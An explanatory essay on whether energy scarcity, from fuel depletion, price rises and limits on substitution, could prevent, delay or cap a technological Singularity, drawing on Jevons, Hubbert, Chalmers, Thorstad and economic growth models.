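# Energy limits and the technological Singularity

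## What the Singularity claim says and how energy could stop it

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence drives technological progress too fast for people to follow or control. Many of its advocates expect it within decades. A common reply is that the world will run short of energy first, since computers, factories and laboratories all need power, and its supply is limited. That reply covers several arguments that rest on different facts, and some would show much less than others.

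### Two versions of the claim

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism most people now have in mind. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, usually dated to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

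Good (1962) had earlier described the same loop in more physical terms. Researchers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times more to reach that of a baby, and then a little more to reach "the baby Newton". Once the machine had learned how it was built, they would set it to work on a successor that was "far more economical and larger". A more economical machine may need less energy for the same work, but a larger one generally needs more.

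Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would only gain an abundance of technology that it never properly absorbed.

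The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued instead from a long historical trend, which he called the law of accelerating returns. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period of technological change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technical innovation doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of its first years. He added that growth stays finite and only looks vertical to the people living through it.

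The Singularity claim has two versions. In the first, technology in general keeps speeding up, with computers, medicine, materials and manufacturing advancing together. In the second, called an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, and each round of improvement is faster or larger than the last. Kurzweil's account includes both, but his trend could continue for a long while without Good's loop, and the loop could in principle start while most other technology stood still. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was already in the Singularity. He described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to the first version.

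General acceleration involves the whole economy, so a shortage of diesel or fertiliser would hurt it as surely as a shortage of electricity. But an intelligence explosion might take place inside a few dozen buildings, and there could be enough energy for those even if the world had too little for everybody.

### Energy and power

The basic unit of energy is the joule, roughly the energy needed to lift a small apple one metre. Power is the rate of using energy, and its unit is the watt, which is one joule per second. Electricity bills use the kilowatt-hour, the energy a 1,000-watt heater uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules.

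| | Power | Energy used in a day |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain | 12 to 20 watts | 0.3 to 0.5 kilowatt-hours |
| One AI accelerator (a chip specialised for AI) | about 1,000 watts | about 24 kilowatt-hours |
| A very large AI data centre | about 1 gigawatt (a billion watts) | about 24 million kilowatt-hours |
| The whole world, all uses | about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) | about 480 billion kilowatt-hours |

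The world figure includes coal, oil, gas and every other source, and electricity is only part of it. It works out to about 2,400 watts per person, more than a hundred times the power a human brain uses. A gigawatt data centre is an enormous load for any local grid but only about one part in 20,000 of the world total, and quoting one of these facts without the other causes a good deal of confusion.

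### Why energy attracts sceptics

Every physical process, including thinking, needs energy, and nothing fully replaces it. A manufacturer who finds copper too expensive can often switch to aluminium, but a power company that replaces coal with wind is only switching to another source of energy. Better engineering reduces the energy a task needs, but not to zero.

History seems to support this. Coal and steam came with the industrial revolution, and oil and electricity with the wave of invention that followed. The pattern also appears in a list of milestones that Kurzweil, a believer in the Singularity, reproduces from the physicist Theodore Modis. The list runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the twentieth century and includes the domestication of fire, the steam engine and nuclear energy. If each great leap needed a new source of energy, a sceptic may fairly ask what the next source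 will be.

These considerations are weaker than they look. An indispensable resource is not necessarily scarce. Every inventor needs oxygen, but nobody expects a lack of oxygen to hold back invention. The history is also ambiguous about cause. Coal lay in the ground for millions of years before anyone built a steam engine, so it is as plausible that a new idea made the energy usable as that the energy made new ideas possible. The same list of milestones also includes writing, the printing press and the invention of zero, none of which relied on a new fuel.

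Some of the best-known discussions of whether the Singularity will happen leave out energy supply. Vinge thought it might fail if engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex hardware, or if single neurons computed far more than most people believed. In the second case, a brain could have up to ten billion times the computing power of the computers of his day. The AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in intelligence would follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments against such growth, none of them about energy supply. Walsh argues, for example, that speed is not intelligence, that improvements bring diminishing returns and that some problems are intractable for any computer.

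Walsh's paper treats energy efficiency as one of the exponential trends that make rapid AI progress conceivable, rather than treating energy as a limit. He cites Koomey's law, the observation that the number of computations per joule has doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s. At that pace, a joule supports roughly eighty times as much computation after ten years. The improvement has been slower since about 2000, but projecting today's energy use per computation far into the future assumes that a decades-long trend will stop.

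### Five ways energy could bind

Energy scarcity means that people want more usable energy than is available at the going price. It can arise in at least five ways, and evidence against one often does not rule out the others.

Fuel could run out, because coal, oil, gas and uranium are finite. What remains tends to be harder to reach, so extracting it takes a growing share of the energy it yields. A sceptic who argues from depletion has to show that supplies will decline before the Singularity and that other sources, especially sunlight, cannot grow fast enough to fill the gap.

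Energy might also become expensive to use even if plenty remains in the ground. That would raise the cost of nearly everything, which could slow economic growth and leave less money for research. A sceptic who makes this argument has to show that a plausible price rise would seriously hinder invention, even though firms can use less energy and AI developers may be willing to pay far more for it than other customers.

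A different argument is that artificial thought may be so inefficient that a machine able to replace a human researcher would need its own power station. The brain runs on only 12 to 20 watts, so anyone making this argument has to show that better chips and algorithms cannot remove the inefficiency.

Another argument concerns the power bottleneck, a delay that occurs when electricity cannot reach a site in time, whatever its price. A developer can have the money, chips and building but still wait years for a grid connection or a turbine. This argument requires evidence that developers cannot avoid the wait, for instance by generating their own electricity, and that AI progress slows substantially during it.

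The last possibility is that waste heat, rather than energy supply, sets the limit. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet must radiate into space. If energy use kept growing for long enough, the Earth's surface would become too hot to live on, even if the energy came from clean sources. This could stop the Singularity only if energy use reached that scale before the Singularity, and not as a result of it.

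Cheap solar panels would answer the argument from depletion but do little for a developer waiting for a transformer. Perfectly efficient computers would remove the worry about wasteful machines, but people might run so many more of them that total energy use still rose. Apart from his forecast for solar power, Kurzweil's general reply was that people who worry about resources project one trend forward as if nothing else would change. He expected nanotechnology in the 2020s to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials, but the decade is more than half over and no such device exists. His complaint about one-sided forecasts is still fair, although it applies equally to people who project computing power forward without considering the power stations it would need.

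### Preventing, delaying and capping

Writers on all sides conflate three conclusions: that energy limits prevent the Singularity, that they delay it, and that they cap how far it goes. The philosopher David Chalmers offers a useful way to separate them. In *The Singularity* (2010), he sets out the case for an intelligence explosion in three steps. There will be AI of at least human level, it will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that will lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research.

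Energy is hard to place in this scheme, as Chalmers notes in a footnote. A shortage of resources might stop people from using a capacity they have, or it might mean they never had the capacity. Only the second is prevention in the full sense. A civilisation that could build the machines but has no spare electricity this decade may have some in the next, while one that used up its accessible fuel before finding a replacement might never be able to build them.

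A delay matters more to some forecasts than to others. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. A ten-year wait for power lines would not change his conclusion, but it would make Vinge's prediction wrong, because its window closes in 2030. For an investor or a government, a delay of that length can be decisive. But a queue for grid connections, which builders can eventually clear, is poor evidence that the Singularity will never come.

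The sceptic's strongest argument from physics is that limited energy would cap the growth in computing speed. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which computers design their own successors. Speed doubles after two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite level within that time. No finite supply of energy permits that. Suppose the first machine runs on a single 1,000-watt accelerator and its successors use the same energy per operation. After 34 doublings, one machine would draw about 17 terawatts, a little less than the whole world uses now. More efficient chips would delay reaching the limit but not remove it.

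Chalmers accepts that finite energy rules out endless growth. He replies that human thought is probably nowhere near the limits of what physics allows, so machines could far surpass it before their growth stops. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a similar argument in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), his answer to Walsh. He agrees that computation has ultimate limits, including energy consumption, but suggests they may be so far off that the process would still look like an explosion to human observers.

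A cap therefore counts against the Singularity only if it is below the level of intelligence the hypothesis requires. The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that most advocates envisage machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and that growth has to keep accelerating until machines reach that level. If such multiples mean anything, a cap at twice human ability would defeat the hypothesis, but one at a million times human ability would not.

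Thorstad bases his own warning on population growth. The number of people on Earth rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one well-known model of 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over 8 billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Growth can accelerate for decades and then level off long before it reaches any physical limit. Thorstad concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who expect the acceleration to last, and he seems right. But this argument supports only doubt about the Singularity. Someone who says that energy in particular will stop it is also making a forecast, and needs evidence about when the limit arrives and how low it is.

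## The argument that fuel will run out first

The oldest energy argument against endless progress is that fuel is finite. Coal, oil and gas still supply most of the world's energy, and burning them uses them up. Economists and geologists have forecast declining supplies since 1865, so there is a long record of forecasts to check.

### Jevons and the rebound effect

The English economist William Stanley Jevons set out the argument in *The Coal Question* (1865). British coal consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year. Jevons calculated that at this rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to about 2,600 million in 1961, far more than he thought British mines could produce. He expected some coal to remain, but thought it would become more expensive as miners had to dig deeper, and that industry would gradually move to countries where coal was still cheap.

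Jevons thought better engines would increase coal use rather than save coal. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two-thirds, yet their total coal consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863 because so many new buyers wanted the cheaper iron. In what economists call the rebound effect, people use more of a service when efficiency makes it cheaper, which cancels some or all of the energy saved.

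The size of the rebound depends on how strongly people respond to price. Suppose a new engine does twice as much work per tonne of coal, so the fuel cost of that work halves. If people buy about 0.5% more work for each 1% fall in cost, they buy 1.4 times as much in total, and coal use falls by 29%. If they buy about 1.5% more instead, the total is 2.8 times as much, and coal use rises by 41%. Coal use is most likely to rise where fuel is a large part of the cost and many more people would buy at a lower price, as was the case for steam power in 1865.

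British coal output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons, about a ninth of Jevons's figure for 1961. He was right that the growth could not last. But the British economy kept growing with the help of oil, gas and nuclear power. Jevons had considered petroleum as a substitute for coal and dismissed it. Britain still had plenty of coal underground when its last coal-fired power station closed in 2024.

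### Hubbert's curve

In the twentieth century, people began to worry about running out of oil rather than coal. M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told a 1956 meeting of the American Petroleum Institute that oil production in any region follows a bell-shaped curve. The industry ignored him, as the energy economist Mark Jaccard recounts in *Peak Oil Will Get Us First Anyway* (2020). Then US production peaked in 1970, about when Hubbert had said it would, and the oil crisis of 1973 made him famous.

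Hubbert drew his first curve by hand and later gave it an equation, known as the logistic model. Let Q be all the oil a region has produced so far, U the total it will ever produce, and P its production this year. The model is

P = r × Q × (1 − Q/U)

where r is the growth rate at the very start. When Q is small, the bracket is close to 1 and production grows exponentially, because each successful field brings in the money and skill to develop more. The bracket is the share of the oil still in the ground. As it shrinks, the remaining oil becomes harder to find and growth slows. Production peaks when half the oil has gone, at a rate of r × U/4, and then declines as a mirror image of its rise.

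In the model, the number of years until the peak is the natural logarithm of (U/Q − 1), divided by r. By 1956 American wells had produced roughly 50 billion barrels. With r at 7% a year, the results are as follows.

| Total the region will ever produce | Years from 1956 to the peak | Output at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 150 billion barrels | 10 | 7.2 million barrels a day |
| 200 billion barrels | 16 | 9.6 million barrels a day |
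| 400 billion barrels | 28 | 19.2 million barrels a day |

Hubbert used totals of 150 and 200 billion barrels, and his peak dates were close to those in the table. The output in the 200 billion row is very near the actual output of 1970. The last row shows why new discoveries did not reassure his followers. Doubling the oil from 200 to 400 billion barrels delays the peak by only twelve years, because production keeps growing in the meantime.

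The weak point is U, which later geologists estimated from production figures alone by plotting P/Q against Q. If the model holds, the points lie on a straight line that reaches zero when Q equals U. This method assumes that geology alone fixes U, but U also depends on drilling technology and what buyers will pay. In 1956 Hubbert expected world output to peak around 2000 at about 34 million barrels a day. Actual output in 2000 was more than twice as high.

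In his 1956 paper *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert expected nuclear power to take over as oil declined, and he did not conclude that civilisation would decline with it.

### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) extended the argument from oil to the whole economy. Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a think tank. Their computer model linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, industry has to devote a growing share of its capital to obtaining scarce resources, until too little is left to replace worn-out factories. Output then collapses during the twenty-first century, and population falls afterwards. When the team doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. They offered these runs as illustrations of how such a system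 behaves, not as forecasts for particular dates.

The book also showed how quickly growing use depletes a stock. Reserves that would last s years at constant use last only ln(1 + g × s)/g years if use grows at a rate g. Known oil reserves would have lasted 31 years at the rate of use at the time. With use growing 3.9% a year, they would have lasted 20 years, and five times as much oil would have lasted 50.

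The arithmetic is correct, but the assumptions about growth and reserves turned out to be wrong. Oil consumption grew much more slowly after 1973, and companies kept adding to their reserves. Green Building Advisor's *the end of peak oil* cites BP figures showing that proven reserves, meaning oil that companies know they can extract profitably, rose 60% from 1,033 billion barrels in 1991 to 1,653 billion in 2011, despite two decades of heavy use. Some analysts dispute BP's figures, and part of the rise came from counting oil that geologists already knew about. BP's estimate for Canada, for example, rose from 40 billion barrels in 1990 to 180 billion in 2000, once the country's oil sands had become profitable to exploit.

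### Energy return on investment

Peak-oil writers respond to the reserve figures mainly by pointing out that oil sands take far more energy to exploit than a gushing well. They measure this with energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent to obtain it. The net energy left for society's other uses is a fraction 1 − 1/EROI of the energy delivered.

| EROI | Share left as net energy | Total needed to deliver 100 units net |
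|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 101 |
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 15 | 93% | 107 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |

When EROI falls from 50 to 10, producers can deliver the same net energy by extracting about 9% more. When it falls from 5 to 2, they must extract 60% more. At an EROI of 1, the source yields no net energy. A steady decline can therefore do little harm for a long time and then suddenly become serious, so an ample supply in the past is poor evidence of an ample supply in the future.

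According to the peak-oil writers Jaccard is answering, the US oil industry used one barrel for every 100 it produced in the 1930s and now uses one for every 15. On those figures, net energy fell only from 99% to 93% of output. Shale oil and oil sands have lower returns, but Jaccard argues that even a steep decline in returns need not make oil much more expensive. He imagines a barrel that costs $100 to produce: $10 for energy, $75 for equipment and $15 for labour and other running costs. He calculates that if the energy input triples over twenty years while equipment becomes 1% cheaper each year, the barrel will cost $103.

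His sum is slightly off, since 1% a year compounds to an equipment cost of about $61 and a total of $106. He also holds the price of energy constant. If the producer has to use its own oil, whose cost is rising, the total is about $109, which still supports his argument. But using $10 of its own oil to produce a $100 barrel implies an EROI of 10, and tripling that input lowers the EROI to 3.3. At an EROI of 2, the same calculation gives $153, even with the cheaper equipment. Better engineering can offset a falling EROI for decades, but not if the EROI falls far enough.

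Solar power is far from that danger if only the panels are counted. A panel that takes one to two years to generate the energy used to make it, and runs for 25 years, has an EROI of about 12 to 25. Including the energy used for batteries and backup plants lowers the figure, and researchers disagree about how much of it to count.

Expanding solar power also takes energy up front, because panels have to be built before they produce any. If panels take 1.5 years to repay their energy and the total number grows by 25% a year, making new ones uses energy equal to about 37% of what the existing ones generate. A society that waited until fuel was short would have to find that energy when it had the least to spare. For now, solar panels provide a small part of the world's energy, so making new ones uses little of the total.

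### Peak oil against the Singularity

Peak oil became a popular movement between 2004 and 2014, when oil was expensive most of the time. Colin Campbell, a British geologist, compared the world's oil to a glass of beer that starts full and ends empty. Robert Hirsch, who wrote a report on the subject for the US government, warned in 2005 that earlier energy transitions had been gradual but this one would be "abrupt and revolutionary". These writers feared that output would start to fall while demand was still rising, though few thought oil was about to run out.

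Not everyone who made this argument predicted catastrophe. In *Energy Descent from Peak Oil*, Barrett (2009) objected to critics who treated the whole peak-oil community as prophets of doom. In Do the Math's *peak oil perspective* (2011), a physicist describes preparing a university course on energy in 2004. He expected to find a sensible path from oil to renewable and nuclear power, but was dismayed by the shortcomings of every alternative, and an early peak in oil would leave uncomfortably little time to fix them.

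For some people this ruled out the Singularity. In *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony* (2026), the host of the C-Realm Podcast describes how he changed his mind. He believed in the Singularity until 2007, when a guest persuaded him that world production of conventional oil had peaked in 2005. Ray Kurzweil did not expect human-level AI until the late 2020s. If fuel was already running short, the host saw little hope that industrial civilisation could keep its research laboratories going for another two decades. The financial crash of 2008 seemed to him to confirm this. His reasoning has the right form for a depletion argument because it compares when fuel would run short with when human-level AI would arrive.

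The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, with more specialists, officials and infrastructure. All of this needs energy, and each addition tends to achieve less than the one before. Societies that cannot find more energy eventually stop gaining from complexity and may collapse, as he believed the western Roman Empire did. Modern research is extremely specialised, so on Tainter's account it should be among the activities most exposed to a decline in energy. LePoire likewise observes in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that growing complexity seems to have required a rising flow of energy in the past, and asks whether it still will.

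Kent Peacock's *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity* (2017) applies similar concerns to the intelligence explosion. Peacock, a philosopher, argues that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate climate change, species loss and technology's dependence on a healthy biosphere. He supports continued work on information technology, but thinks it reckless to count on hypothetical advances in AI to rescue people from an ecological crisis already under way. He would rather invest in human ingenuity, which has a record of getting humans out of trouble.

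His case would still hold if someone discovered unlimited oil, since burning it would make the climate worse. That makes it stronger as a warning about the environment, but it also means that the argument depends more on environmental damage than on a lack of fuel. A believer in the Singularity may well share his faith in ingenuity and expect AI to supply more of it.

People who expect a long decline in energy also argue that the alternatives depend on the fuels they are meant to replace. Diesel trucks carry the ore for solar panels, and gas or coal heats the furnaces that make steel and cement. Ores are becoming poorer, so each tonne of metal takes more energy to extract. A new mine takes 7 to 15 years to go from exploration to production. Higher prices help only up to a point, because customers eventually cannot pay them. The economy then slows, prices fall again and investors become wary.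 Some of these writers take consolation in the idea that a society without the energy to build superhuman AI would be safe from it.

Companies depend on diesel and coal because of the machinery they own today. Mines can use electric trucks instead, and steelmakers can use electric furnaces. The argument does show that replacing the old equipment takes time and is easier while fuel is still abundant.

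### Prices and substitutes

Economists have usually answered that shortages correct themselves. Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that a shortage raises prices, which gives people a reason to find more of the resource, use less of it or invent a replacement. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals of Ehrlich's choosing would be cheaper in ten years, adjusted for inflation, and he won. But later analysts found that Simon would have lost in most other ten-year periods of the twentieth century. Prices can stay high for a decade even if his mechanism works in the long run.

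William Nordhaus made the economic reply more precise in 1973 with the idea of a backstop technology, an energy source plentiful enough to use indefinitely, at a known but higher cost. If engineers can make fuel from the backstop for $100 a barrel, oil cannot stay at $200 for long, because someone will build the plants. Nordhaus had in mind breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume but never became a commercial success. The argument also applies to other technologies. Germany made fuel from coal during the Second World War, South Africa has done so for decades, and Qatar exports diesel made from natural gas.

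Jaccard finds the best evidence against the depletion argument in the 1970s, the decade that had seemed to prove it. The price of oil rose from $3 to $12 a barrel in 1973 and reached $40 after the Iranian revolution of 1979. Power companies switched to coal, gas and nuclear energy, cars became more efficient, and drillers opened up Alaska and the North Sea. The price collapsed to below $20 in 1986 and, apart from a brief spike, stayed low for another 15 years. Jaccard replaces Campbell's analogy of a beer glass with one of a pub whose bartender keeps finding kegs in the far corners of a huge cellar.

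The same episode supports part of the pessimists' case. When the oil price collapsed in 1986, most work on oil sands, shale and liquid fuel from coal stalled, and companies did not resume it on a large scale until prices rose after 2003. Companies invest based on the price they expect over a project's life, and a volatile price is a poor guide to what the world will need in twenty years.

A shortage of oil might not hold back automation. Some peak-oil writers expected human labour to replace machines as energy became expensive, but expensive oil could give employers another reason to buy robots. A security guard drives to work and may spend some of his wages on a flight abroad, while a robot doing his job needs only a little electricity.

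Oil matters even less to an intelligence explosion, which would take place inside data centres. Oil generated a fifth of America's electricity in the early 1970s but generates less than 1% today. A decline in oil would therefore threaten the chips' power supply far less than the economy that pays for them and ships them around the world.

### What happened to oil

Pessimists were right about conventional oil, the kind that flows freely from a well. The C-Realm host says its output never again exceeded the high of 2005 to 2006. He cites no source, but the International Energy Agency (IEA) has also placed the peak in that decade. He thinks the pessimists got this largely right but were "catastrophically wrong" about what came next.

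Geologists had known since 1953 about the shale oil in the Bakken formation, beneath North Dakota and Montana, but nobody could extract it profitably from the rock. After prices rose in 2003, companies combined horizontal drilling with fracking, which cracks the rock under pressure. Bakken output went from almost nothing to over a million barrels a day by 2015, Jaccard reports, and total US production doubled from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to 10 million in 2018. Hubbert's curve had fitted the American figures well for half a century before it failed.

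World oil output grew too. Econbrowser's *The death of peak oil* (2013) quotes a forecaster who did not believe output could exceed 84 million barrels a day. In October 2026 it was 105.4 million, during a war that had closed off much of the Gulf's supply. The IEA expects an average of 108.1 million in 2027, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026).

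The *Global Energy Assessment* (2012), cited by Jaccard, found that people had burned about one trillion barrels of oil and that five trillion remained, including shale, heavy oil and oil sands. At the October 2026 rate of use, that would last about 130 years. If use grew by 2% a year, it would last about 64, still well beyond 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. The five trillion is an estimate of what could technically be extracted, not of what companies can extract cheaply or quickly, so output could peak much sooner. But geological limits alone would be far from enough to cause a shortage severe enough to stop research by mid-century.

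Do the Math's *Feynman's Sentence* (2026) argues that it is a fallacy to expect a lucky streak to continue because it has not yet broken, and that nothing guarantees another windfall like fossil fuels every few generations. That is a fair objection to treating shale as proof that a new source will always turn up, but it does not revive the forecast that oil would fail in time to prevent the Singularity.

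### Sudden shortages with fuel still in the ground

In 2026, war between Iran and the United States and Israel caused a large global oil shortage by disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. At the worst point, global oil supply was down by 16 million barrels a day, according to TASS's *Global oil demand to fall by 2.7 mln bpd in 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier.

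The war cut oil supply by 16 million barrels a day, about 15% of the world total. On a Hubbert curve with the 7% growth rate used above, output takes about twelve years after the peak to fall that far. The war caused that drop within months, so it was a harsher but much shorter test of how the economy copes with losing oil than the early years of a geological decline would be.

The economy was strained but did not collapse. Prices rose less than the IEA would have expected from such a loss, because companies held large stocks, governments released emergency reserves, Gulf exporters found other routes and producers elsewhere pumped more. North Sea crude for immediate delivery reached $136 a barrel in early October and fell to around $93 by mid-November. The Business Times' *Oil settles US$2 per barrel lower as market weighs mounting supply* (2026) reported that US production was at a record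 high by December.

That resilience was expensive and relied partly on drawing down stored oil. The US emergency reserve fell to 270.5 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982, and could not cushion a second shock of the same size. European diesel still cost 77% more in November than before the war. The closure also cut off supplies of fertiliser, aluminium and the helium that chipmakers use. A geological decline in supply would be slower, but a ceasefire would not end it, and governments could not make up the shortfall from storage for long.

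The depletion argument holds up only in its claim that a badly managed transition can do serious damage, even when there is plenty of fuel underground. People need particular fuels in particular places, and replacing the equipment that burns them takes years. Governments can make matters worse by fighting over supplies or turning food crops into fuel. Such a crisis might delay the Singularity by years, especially if it led to war or a long depression. The extent to which expensive energy slows growth and invention is a separate question, but nothing in the history of coal or oil suggests that fuel will run out before the Singularity.

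The shock also gave countries a reason to move away from oil sooner. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports the agency's view that the shock is "turbocharging" electrification. In an IEA scenario described in Khaleej Times' *Energy-security response to Iran war could cut oil demand by 4%* (2026), oil demand could fall to 97 million barrels a day by 2035 and 85 million by 2050 if governments respond with faster electrification and greater efficiency. Oil would then peak because demand fell, as Jaccard suggested it might. The agency adds that inadequate grids and power supplies could slow this shift.

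## What dear energy does to economic growth and invention

Expensive energy could hold back the Singularity even if fuel never runs out, but economists have often replied that energy spending is too small a share of the economy to do so much damage. Both sides cite the oil shocks of the 1970s, which are the main test.

### The cost-share rule

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that when an industry in a competitive economy becomes slightly less productive, total output falls by the size of the loss multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year). So if energy accounts for 5% of costs and a country loses 10% of its energy, output falls by about 0.5%. Baqaee explains in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (2025) that the result doesn't depend on how complicated the supply chains are or how easily buyers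 can find a substitute.

The rule works because firms buy energy until one more kilowatt-hour is worth no more to them than it costs. When they lose a little energy, they give up the uses they valued least, which were worth roughly the price of the energy. The price is a poor guide to the harm from a large loss, which could also cut into uses worth far more, such as keeping a city's hospitals running.

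Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, compare the retailer Walmart with American electricity producers. Most people would expect a loss of electricity to do more harm than an equal loss at Walmart, since shoppers can go to another shop but a factory without electricity stops. Hulten's rule implies equal harm, because each has sales of about 4% of US GDP. The rule fails for large losses because these shares change. When buyers cannot easily use less of something scarce, its price rises faster than its use falls, so it takes a larger share of spending and each further unit lost does more damage.

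Spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world output in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that between 1973 and 1980 oil production fell about 13% behind its average growth path. Hulten's rule uses the share from before the crisis:

1.8% × 13% = 0.23% of world output

Baqaee and Farhi use the average of the shares before and after, which is 4.7%:

4.7% × 13% = 0.61% of world output

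Baqaee and Farhi's correction multiplies the estimated damage by 2.6. That ratio is more reliable than the total because it does not depend on the 13%, which they concede is open to dispute. A 2017 draft of the same paper put the loss at 2.4% of world output, against 0.7% under the simple rule. Even with the correction, a loss of 0.61% is only about two months of normal growth.

They also simulated the US economy industry by industry. A large fall in productivity did much more harm in oil and gas than in retail trade, although the two have similar sales. Nearly every industry uses oil and gas, and diverting more supplies to drillers does little to raise production. Productivity gains helped the economy less than equal losses hurt it. This fits the economist James Hamilton's finding that a rise in the oil price affects the economy much more than a fall.

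Hamilton's work is also the main reason to think that 0.61% is too low. He found that sharp rises in the oil price came before almost every American recession since the Second World War. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out that these price rises seem to matter far more than the size of the oil industry would suggest. Baqaee and Farhi leave out financial trouble and falls in consumer spending, both of which can turn a shortage into a recession. But the timing doesn't prove that oil caused the recessions. A boom can push up the oil price shortly before it ends for other reasons, and Ben Bernanke and two colleagues argued in 1997 that much of the damage came from central bankers raising interest rates in response to the price rises.

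### When everything else grows and energy does not

The Singularity raises a different problem from an oil embargo. Energy might stay the same while machines, software and knowledge multiply around it. A simple model shows how much would depend on substitution. Let Y be output, E energy and X everything else, with all three starting at 1 and energy at 5% of total cost:

Y = (0.95 X^ρ + 0.05 E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

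The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces another when their relative prices change. As an example, energy stays at 1 while everything else grows by a factor of 100.

With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes Y = X^0.95 × E^0.05, and output rises to 100^0.95, or about 79 times its starting level. With an elasticity of 0.2, ρ is −4, and the X term, which covers everything except energy, shrinks almost to nothing. Output then rises to only about 0.05^(−1/4), or 2.1 times its starting level, and multiplying X by another million would add almost nothing.

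| Elasticity of substitution | Output after everything else grows 100-fold | Highest output possible with energy fixed | Energy's share of cost after the 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 times | no limit | 5% |
| 0.8 | 66 times | 160,000 times | 14% |
| 0.5 | 17 times | 20 times | 84% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | almost 100% |
| 0.02 | 1.06 times | 1.06 times | almost 100% |

All five economies start with the same energy bill, so a small bill today is not evidence that energy cannot limit growth later. A mild shortage also provides little evidence either way. If energy falls by 10%, output falls by 0.5% with an elasticity of 1 and by 0.6% with an elasticity of 0.2. If energy falls by half, output falls by 3% and 13%, respectively.

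People who cite energy's small share of costs as proof that it hardly matters are assuming, often without saying so, that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is near 1, while people who call energy irreplaceable are assuming it is near zero.

### How easily the economy replaces energy

The elasticity depends heavily on how long people have to adjust. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, estimated it from annual US figures for coal, oil and gas. Spending on fuel as a share of output followed the price closely, rising steeply in the 1970s and falling after 1981. With an elasticity of 1, the share would have stayed constant, because a doubling of the price would halve fuel use. The best fit was an elasticity close to zero, and they set it at 0.02 in much of their analysis.

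People have more choice over longer periods. A haulage company whose fuel bill doubles has to keep running the trucks it owns, but it can buy more economical ones when they wear out. Casey (2017), in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change*, represents this with a putty-clay model, in which firms can choose how much energy a machine will need before they buy it but cannot change it afterwards. The model reproduces both the weak response of energy use to prices in the short run and the stronger response in the long run, which a model with a constant elasticity of 1 cannot do. Hassler and colleagues report that other modellers use elasticities of around 0.4 to 0.5 for periods of five or ten years.

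These estimates support the sceptic more than the usual talk of small energy bills suggests. At 0.5, an economy with fixed energy could grow at most twentyfold. But the estimates cover only changes people made with technology they had or could soon buy, so they don't show how far decades of invention could reduce the need for energy.

### The productivity slowdown

Growth in US output per hour of work slowed sharply after 1973 and did not recover until the mid-1990s. Nordhaus's *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* examines the slowdown by industry. According to the NBER's summary, *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005), pipelines, car repair, and oil and gas extraction slowed the most. Industries hit by the energy crises, including electricity, car making and air travel, accounted for about two-thirds of the slowdown.

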